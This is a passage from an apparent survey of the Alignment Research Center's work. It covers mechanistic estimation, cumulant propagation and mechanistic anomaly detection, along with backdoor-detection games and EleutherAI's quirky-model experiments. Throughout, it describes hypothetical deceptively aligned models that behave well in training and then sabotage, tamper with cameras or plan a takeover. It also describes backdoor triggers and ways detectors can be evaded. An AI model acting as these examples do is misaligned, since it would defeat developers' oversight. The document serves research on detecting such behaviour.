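This estimate is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC responds that there should then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator should return 1 only when given that explanation. This rule is useful because a deceptively aligned model also behaves well on every input its developers test, so an estimator that generalised from those tests would rate the model as safe.

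A mechanistic estimator may still choose inputs at random. Alignment Research Center gives an example in which each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even count of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd count. To estimate the average score, both a sampler and a mechanistic estimator can add up the scores of m random numbers. The sampler then divides the total by m, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰ because it does not treat the checked scores as evidence about the rest. The same rule applies to the parts of a network, since two neurons that rise and fall together on 100 inputs might not do so on others.

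### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as its first standard for judging whether a mechanistic estimate is good enough. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

Let M be a network's architecture, meaning its layout, and let θ be its weights. The network takes a context c and a further input x, both strings of bits, and returns the number M(θ, c, x). For a given context, let μ(c) and σ²(c) be the mean and variance of the output over all x. Sampling estimates μ(c) by averaging the network's output on 1/ε² random values of x, which gives an expected squared error of ε²σ²(c). With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs and gives an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

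According to the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant multiple of θ's length, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is the time that sampling takes, up to a constant factor;
- averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than sampling's, so that E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[σ²(c)];
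- G is mechanistic.

The context prevents a trivial solution. Without it, there would be only one average to estimate, so π could contain the answer and G could copy it. An explanation about as long as the weights is too short to contain a separate answer for every possible context, so it has to describe something useful across many of them.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks an estimator can do worse than sampling only if the estimator has missed some structure. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple estimate gives an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference may arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. If the explanation includes this correlation, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit.

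Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and that the circuit returns 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 ways to set them for no further reason. Given an explanation that only 10 bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases, which is much quicker than 10,000 random runs. If it only has time for 512, it checks those and assumes that half of the rest return 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. Cases like this are why the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC expects a method that matches sampling everywhere to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

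### Building the explanation during training

If the principle is true, an explanation exists, but developers still have to find it. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle addresses this. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, and produces weights θ = T(s). The claim is that for every T, there is an explaining algorithm that produces the explanation π from the same seed in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The condition on G's error is the same as before, except that the average is now over random seeds as well as random contexts.

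The explaining algorithm would run alongside gradient descent and update the explanation whenever the weights changed. If it took as long as training, the alignment tax would be 100 per cent, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

ARC also has a reason from cryptography for analyzing a network during training. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe this is possible. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network could be relied on to reveal how it works. An algorithm that had tracked the structure as it formed during training would not need to unscramble it.

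The known methods of obfuscation depend on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. If those assumptions were false, ARC would have a weaker reason to watch training, although recording structure as it forms might still be easier than recovering it afterwards. The possibility of obfuscation is a worst-case argument against any method that uses only the final weights, and it doesn't suggest that gradient descent tends to produce obfuscated networks.

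When the explaining algorithm watches training, the estimator may be unable to check the resulting explanation. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from the expected value. The explaining algorithm can record that the final weights are an unlucky draw, because it has followed the search, but it can't give the estimator a short proof. ARC is content for the estimator to use the explanation unchecked, since the principle already requires accuracy on average over training runs. ARC doubts that requiring a check would be feasible, because it would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of weights.

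### Results on random networks

In ARC's earlier experiments, mechanistic methods did not perform best. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers, the kind of network used in language models, would produce certain rare outputs. They used small transformers with one to four layers. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the network's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that bias. The researchers then moved to simpler networks, where they could develop the theory.

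In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found methods that compete with sampling on several problems about random mathematical objects. One is to estimate how often a random direction falls on the correct side of several random planes at once. ARC describes later work that extends such methods to other averages of random products.

The largest published result is for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), basic neural networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each number in the result. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues mostly use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They draw the weights at random from a normal distribution, then estimate that particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

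Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes how the numbers in each layer are distributed and uses that summary to calculate one for the next layer, without running any input through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

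For example, the number that enters a ReLU in the first layer is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is exactly normal, with mean zero. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is about 2 in these networks. The average after the ReLU is therefore about

√2/√(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56.

In later layers the numbers are correlated and no longer exactly normal, so the calculation becomes approximate. Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to some order K. A larger K takes more computation but gives a smaller error in wide networks.

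They prove that for a fixed number of layers, and with polynomials in place of ReLU, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling needs time O(n²/ε²) for the same error. The result holds when ε² is at most of order 1/n². It guarantees an advantage over sampling in sufficiently wide networks, but does not establish how wide they have to be.

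Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They obtained the correct answers by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage fell to a factor of between 10 and 100. With 8 hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. The algorithms also often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

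Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. In networks with 4 hidden layers, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often it would return 1. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller, and it kept beating every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. A catastrophe detector would have to measure rare events, so this is the most encouraging result for ARC's plan. But the networks in this test had random weights, so no training process had hidden the events.

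Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random network twice as wide, using gradient descent on mechanistic estimates. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the small network's weights stopped being random.

A public contest has since tested how well mechanistic methods work on deeper networks. ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Contestants write a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The program may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. The example networks had 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced networks four times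 as deep.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in Phase 1 mostly used variations of sampling. In response, the organisers changed the networks for Phase 2 to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which they expected to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the error of their method grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The change reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. The Phase 1 results are evidence that known mechanistic methods still perform worse than sampling on networks that are deep for their width, even when the weights are random.

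### Trained networks

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the whole programme of explaining neural networks to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so estimating the behaviour of random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder and does not yet have such a method.

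Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because high-order cumulants have little effect on the result. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that ignores them will give wrong estimates. ARC hopes the explanation could list the ones to track. The list would have to change during training, and the estimator would have to process it quickly enough to compete with sampling.

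ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. Its researchers describe the network's function as a polynomial and put the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The estimator must then sum an infinite series of combinations of these coefficients. By the end of 2025, the researchers could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and were looking for a more efficient method for other cases.

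The Alignment Research Center has also studied very small trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain one of these networks, the researchers have to estimate its accuracy mechanistically.

The smallest network they describe in detail has 10 weights and finds the smaller of two numbers. Its output depends on the sign of a simple expression,

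a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input. The researchers worked out these regions from the weights. The network can make a mistake only when the two numbers are very close, and the widths of the error regions give a failure rate of about 1 in 13,000. Reaching that precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

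A good estimate may still leave out part of the explanation, so ARC also uses surprise accounting. This adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts used in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given those facts. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the network with 10 weights, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparisons between coefficients for 4, and the near-equality of two pairs of coefficients for about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than the optimisation supplied by training.

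The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so checking every region soon becomes impossible. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They consider this the largest network they more or less fully understand.

Despite substantial effort, they could not fully explain a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They identified what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute. For example, one tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest one. This taught them enough to design a network by hand that reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other neurons had dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in their design. They also could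 not calculate how the small errors in their explanation added up, so they could not use it to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

People did much of this analysis by looking for features they could recognise, but ARC ultimately wants to explain networks without that kind of understanding. Even so, the results show that ARC is far from explaining a language model with billions of weights. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

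### Two bets about explanations

Christiano describes ARC's agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He argues that when physicists and mathematicians find a surprising result in a computation, they have almost always managed to understand it well enough for their calculations to agree with it. Neural networks are much larger than other computations, but he sees no reason for them to be fundamentally different. He thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

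The second bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians find and explain phenomena by hand. Developers now use gradient descent to find far more complicated behaviours, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations too. Christiano considers this bet much riskier than the first and gives it less than even odds. The history of mathematics gives it limited support, because mathematicians choose which problems to work on, whereas ARC would have to explain whatever training produced.

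The work on random networks suggests that deduction can beat sampling when there is little hidden structure, but it barely tests how hard it is to find an explanation, because a random network doesn't need one. The network with 432 weights is a more direct test of that. Gradient descent found it easily, and skilled researchers have not explained it, but they worked largely by hand, and ARC hopes to automate the search.

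*A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. Its author's best guess is that explanations will be compressed descriptions. For instance, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could completely describe AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. But running this program means repeating all of AlphaZero's training, so a usable explanation would probably also need longer descriptions that run faster.

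### Facts that come from the world

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical that its plan would succeed and has published a criticism of it. His main concern is facts that a network has learned from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a person of that name became president, and nothing inside the network explains why he did. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities, and argues that an explanation has to include some of them without explaining them further. But if "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" can also be left unexplained, the explanation won't reveal when a model is behaving well only to deceive its developers. He knew of no principled way to decide which regularities can be left unexplained.

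Another difficulty, which Matolcsi calls capacity allocation, is deciding how much effort to put into explaining each fact. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An algorithm that searches for the best explanation might put all its effort into rediscovering a theory of gravity that the model never learned, and have none left for explaining the part of the model that plans a deception.

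Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plans had changed. In 2025 its researchers had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. They now aim to explain everything that follows from computation alone. An estimator should deduce how much losing a queen reduces a network's chance of winning against a given opponent, and its answer should be more accurate than an estimate from playing the two programs against each other many times. Only facts about the source of the data have to be learned by observation.

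ARC would also prefer the simplest facts that fit the data. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple regularity. But Christiano thinks the fact that a model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would accept it as a basic fact about the world. *A Mike's-Eye View* adds that sampling is safer for learning about the world than for testing a model, because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, whereas nothing has optimised nature to fool them.

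On capacity allocation, Christiano says that ARC no longer plans to choose which of a network's behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation of about a trillion numbers, covering all the structure the network learned. The estimator would handle unstructured details, and could work out more of them when it had more time. ARC must still choose which facts to learn from the data, and Christiano would include whatever is needed to predict the network's performance in training. He expects this to cover at least everything the network could have learned about the world.

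These replies make the plan clearer but more demanding. Matolcsi asked how an algorithm could pick out the structure that matters, and Christiano answered that it should capture all of the structure. He acknowledges that this is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. Nobody has yet captured all the learned structure of a network with 432 weights.

Matolcsi also points out that good explanations often refer to the goals of other agents. A shopper who doesn't know where the food comes from still expects it on the shelves, because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains a normal picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. Christiano agrees that an explanation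 of one AI cannot guarantee that any AI it builds will be safe. He says ARC's methods are meant to align systems like today's, and that an aligned AI could then use them on its successors.

He is fairly confident about handling facts from the outside world. He thinks ARC could test its ideas soon after it learned to explain networks in closed settings, such as a Python interpreter, where the rules are known exactly. If the agenda fails, he expects it to fail in those closed settings as well.

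## Detecting when a model acts for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build heuristic explanations, a kind of formal account of a network's behaviour. These might also help people judge a single case, a use Christiano described in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input on which a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason. With a working detector, the owner of the SmartVault, an imaginary building with a diamond in it, would only need to know whether the predictor forecasts a visible diamond for the usual reason. The owner would not need a reporter that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones.

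### Normal reasons

The developers first collect cases in which the video shows the diamond and the diamond really is there. The predictor's weights produce the right video forecast in these cases, which is remarkable because a picture of a diamond is a very specific arrangement of millions of pixels, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks like the same object from one moment to the next.

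One explanation for this pattern is that the developers trained the predictor to match reality. Christiano instead wants an explanation that starts from the finished weights and shows how they produce the pattern. That explanation would depend on the predictor. One predictor might treat objects as basic things that persist over time, while another might track atoms and light, so that the diamond's persistence follows from a great deal of physics.

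The developers then ask whether the same explanation covers a new case. Suppose the explanation is that the picture stays the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms and into the cameras. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation no longer applies. The picture now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails at a later step, because the light from the atoms no longer determines the picture.

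Even if a thief replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica, a diamond would still be on camera for an unusual reason. A diamond normally lasts because small disturbances cannot push its atoms out of place. In this case, somebody planned an enormous disturbance that would end in the same arrangement of atoms. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the normal reason. If an action did leave the normal reason intact, he thinks it would be plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

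To state the problem formally, let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks in the forecast. Let D be the trusted set and E[f] the average of f over D. The value of f varies within D, and the explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input x*, the problem is to find how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D. As an invented example, suppose the trusted average is 0.6 and the new input scores 1. If the normal reasons account for only 0.1 of the difference of 0.4, something new is responsible for the other 0.3.

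Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual objects. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC gave the example of a factory that measures its products and rejects any that are far from the average. An AI developer could reject unusual inputs in the same way. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks at how the model handles an input. A model may handle a strange input in an ordinary way. For example, a model that has learned to add might use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has ever received. A model might also handle an innocent-looking input in a way it never has before.

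Christiano suggested testing the idea in small artificial worlds. One is a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the trusted cases, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first does, a glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled from the first sensor to the second. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. A good detector would flag this case even though the readings are identical.

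### Deceptive alignment and backdoors

Christiano hopes the same method would catch a deceptively aligned model. He imagines a video predictor whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately because it has worked out that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion.

The same parts of the network may produce both honest and dishonest answers. But during training the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the video, whereas during the rebellion they vary with its strategy. A detector that tracked the sources of variation could flag the first dishonest answer, and the developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano concedes that this would not be enough if a shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if people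 could not judge the flagged case.

Researchers have no reliable way to produce a deceptively aligned model to test a detector on, so they use backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. Because the researchers insert the backdoor themselves, they know which outputs come from it. Christiano proposed a contest in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker inserts the backdoor. The defender sees each input as it arrives and only has to recognise whether it contains the trigger. Christiano expects this to be far easier than inspecting a model for backdoors without an input to examine.

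Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the contest into a mathematical game:

- The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f that returns 0 or 1.
- A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger x*.
- The attacker chooses a second function f*, which must differ from f at x* but may differ from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
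- The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two ordinary functions that differ on a few inputs, pick one of those inputs as the trigger, and call either function the backdoored one, so the defender would have no way to tell which it was.

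If the defender has unlimited computation, whether it can win depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

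The winning method is to train a new model on samples from the suspect one and compare the two models' answers on the given input. With m samples, the chance that the new model predicts wrongly is at most about d/m, and the chance that the samples include an input on which f and f* differ is at most mε. If d is 1,000, ε is one in a billion and m is a million, each chance is at most about 0.1 per cent. The defender can reduce the risk further by training several new models on fresh samples and taking a majority vote.

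Limits on computation help the attacker. Christiano and colleagues showed that a defender can efficiently detect backdoors in any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit from any efficient defender, and Boolean circuits can express essentially anything neural networks can. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, detecting a backdoor takes only about as long as evaluating one tree.

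ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses how far these results apply to deceptive models. A deceptive model that misbehaved too often for the first theorem to apply would also misbehave during training, and gradient descent would correct it, which seems to favour the defender. However, the defence works by training new models that are unlikely to have seen the random trigger. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about when it can get away with misbehaving, and a newly trained model might become deceptive for the same reason the first one did.

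The impossibility result relies on the same program scrambling that already gives ARC a reason to analyse networks during training. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such precise scrambling, but ARC still takes the result seriously because most trained networks are hard to read even without deliberate scrambling. In the game, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor, and a record of training might serve as such a key.

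### Experiments with quirky models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has run the main experiments on language models. It used the quirky models described earlier, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. A detector learns only from Alice cases and gives each new case an anomaly score. AUROC measures the detector's performance as the chance that a random Bob case scores higher than a random Alice case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

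The first experiments, in 2023, gave an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could have done well just by noticing that "Alice" was missing, as EleutherAI acknowledged in its *MAD research update*. The group therefore made a harder test, with 16 names that cue the model to answer correctly and 16 that cue it to make errors. The trusted set used four names of the first kind, and the test set used the other 12 along with 12 of the second kind. As in 2023, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard.

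One of the simplest detectors, which was also one of the best, measures how far a model's activations on a new input are from their average on the trusted set, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. On the model Mistral 7B, it averaged 0.87 across the datasets. A detector that could also examine the whole batch of unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94. Examining a batch is reasonable when developers can collect suspicious cases and review them later, but it doesn't help if the first anomaly is catastrophic.

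EleutherAI also tried detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the model's answer, which is closer to looking for the reason behind that answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

The results were worse on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that worked on every model and task. The best average AUROC on Llama was 0.76 for detectors that score one case at a time and 0.79 for those with access to the whole batch. The table gives AUROC on five datasets where both models had learned to make Bob's errors.

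| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detectors did very well on arithmetic with both models. On city populations, they did well with Mistral but were close to chance with Llama. On sentiment (judging whether a text is positive or negative), the average detector was close to chance with both. The best detector's scores overstate how well detection would work in practice, because a user would not know in advance which detector to choose.

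Combining detectors would probably not help much, because they tended to fail on the same datasets. The scores of two common activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. The detectors' success depended mostly on how far apart the activations for the two kinds of name were, and these activations were closer together in Llama.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results "discouraging". Llama's errors were weaker than Mistral's, but the detectors missed them even on some datasets where they were unmistakable. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

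One result does support Christiano's idea. On many questions Bob's faulty method happens to give the right answer, so Bob's output matches Alice's. On Mistral, the best batch detector still reached 0.93 on these questions, compared with 0.96 where the answers differed, so it could recognise an unusual process even when the answer was ordinary.

Attackers can evade detectors that read activations, so *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead measures how a model's loss on each input responds to many small random changes to the model's weights. Since nobody knows the correct answer to a new input, the method computes the loss against the model's original answer. If the model uses the same mechanism on two inputs, its losses on them should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input whose loss correlates only weakly with the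 losses on trusted inputs.

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to reply with a hateful sentence when a prompt contained a trigger. Their detector scored at least 0.98 in every test. In one test, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, and the four activation-based detectors they also tested scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

These tests are easier than the problem Christiano had in mind, because the hateful reply was unlike any reply in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky addition model, where Alice and Bob both answer true or false, and separated the two perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and EleutherAI's detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition with harder questions. Testing on city populations or sentiment would have been more informative. The method is also slow, taking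 about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion weights, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Explanations with many parts

The trusted set may contain a few thefts that nobody noticed, and the explanation would then include tampering among the reasons why the diamond appears safe. Christiano's 2022 proposal allows for this. Suppose the explanation consists of separate reasons, each accounting for a share of the trusted cases. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones together account for less than a fraction ε of the cases. Any list of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases might then be the full list of good reasons, so the detector flags a new case if at least one such list fails to explain it.

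For example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90 per cent of the trusted cases, a guard stops a thief in 9.99 per cent, and someone tampers with the camera in 0.01 per cent. The developers set ε at 0.1 per cent, so an acceptable list must cover at least 99.9 per cent of the cases. A list without tampering covers 99.99 per cent, so the detector flags tampering. A list without the guard covers only 90.01 per cent, so every acceptable list must include the guard, and the detector doesn't flag a new case in which the guard stops a thief.

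The method has trouble if the explanation splits into too many parts. Suppose the explanation treats the guard's work as 999 different kinds of defence, each accounting for 0.01 per cent of cases. A list can omit any one of them and still cover 99.99 per cent of cases, so the detector flags every successful defence as well as tampering.

Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could clean the trusted set more thoroughly and use a smaller ε, although in this example they would have to make tampering rarer than any single kind of defence. They could also ask the AI for a range of plans in which the different reasons appear about as often as usual. He adds that the reasons have to be like terms in a sum, because if a list could include or exclude individual cases, some acceptable list would always leave out the new case, and the detector would flag everything.

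Keenan and colleagues tested how contamination of the trusted set affects their detector, using an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the basic detector's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and another version's fell from 0.997 to 0.88. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The detector can therefore tolerate some contamination, at least for this one backdoor.

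### Harmless novelty

A detector that flags everything new will also flag good behaviour. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, a clever defence against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering with the camera. Christiano pointed this out in his original post. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher and critic of the wider agenda, gives a more extreme example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of the usual reason would include this defence and exclude tampering. He expects false alarms even if a thief uses an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations. He also doubts that this disagreement means much while nobody has an algorithm to test.

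Xu distinguishes between new cases that come from the same distribution as the trusted set and those that don't. If a million trusted cases contain no example of some mechanism, new cases from the same distribution will rarely use it. Developers could then flag everything unfamiliar and expect a false alarm only about once in a million cases. This limit on false alarms no longer applies when the world changes and new cases come from a different distribution.

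Christiano gives two reasons the method could be useful despite such false alarms. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms might still find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. And if the aim is only to catch deceptive alignment, people could review the unfamiliar cases instead of forbidding them.

ARC's more ambitious reply is that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but may be in the vault for any reason. Filan tested this with a story in which the devil will take the diamond unless the AI beats him at chess. Winning at chess is very different from building walls, but if the AI wins, the diamond is still in the vault and appears on camera for the normal reason, so the detector should accept this outcome.

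Christiano and Xu suggest using two sensors to make the distinction. Suppose a camera points at the diamond and a scale sits underneath it, and the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases. Each sensor then detects a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect one in 25 per cent of cases, but both detect one in about 50 per cent because the diamond affects both. Any explanation that covers nearly all of the trusted cases has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare coincidence of two separate faults.

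For a new case, the detector looks for an explanation that still covers nearly all the trusted cases and accounts for each sensor's reading, but not for the two readings occurring together. If someone has tampered with both sensors separately, such an explanation exists, so the detector flags the case. If the AI has won the chess game, only the diamond's presence can explain the readings. It also explains why they agree, so the detector accepts the case.

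Matolcsi describes a version of this idea that removes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the cameras then contradict each other. They would if the AI had tampered with only half of them. If the AI instead carries out half of an honest defence, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will agree that the diamond has gone. Matolcsi thinks this could be useful, but it fails if the thief also tries to tamper with the cameras. Half of the AI's defence would then protect only half of the cameras, their pictures would conflict, and the detector would flag an honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The AI might also hire people to do the tampering, and hiring someone may have no half-finished version that leaves the cameras in conflict.

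### When deception is the usual reason

Allowing for a small fraction ε of bad cases doesn't help if the bad mechanism also produces most of the model's good behaviour. Matolcsi argues that a deceptively aligned model might betray its developers for its usual reason, because it always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run. It might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training.

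Filan raised a similar problem with an AI that is trained until day 40 and follows the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that every day of training came before day 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the explanation doesn't apply and the detector raises an alarm, without having to predict what the AI will do next.

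But Xu accepted that the same rule would create false alarms. If the model also relied on the year being before 2024, the detector would raise an alarm on New Year's Day 2024. A definition of the normal reason narrow enough to catch the takeover would also flag many harmless changes, while a broader one might miss the takeover. Matolcsi sees no argument that a suitable definition exists between the two.

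ARC sometimes avoids this difficulty by assuming that developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from what the slow model would answer, and the task is to detect this without running the slow model. Matolcsi agrees that this makes the problem precise, but doubts that it makes the problem easier. For example, the slow model might play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one is a neural network that plays well without this search. To catch the network deliberately playing a bad move, ARC would have to find out how the network's activations correspond to steps in the search, and he cannot imagine how they would.

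*A Mike's-Eye View*, an account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection by June 2026. The researcher thinks a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. But nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher could not say how it would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either, although many colleagues were still optimistic. ARC is concentrating on explaining why models perform well. A detector would need such an explanation before it could check whether a new case fits it.

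## Guaranteed safe AI: writing the specification and demanding a proof

Guaranteed safe AI requires checking only a model's output and the certificate that comes with it, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection would require examining the model's internal reasons for that output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of designs that several of them had been developing separately.

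### World model, specification and verifier

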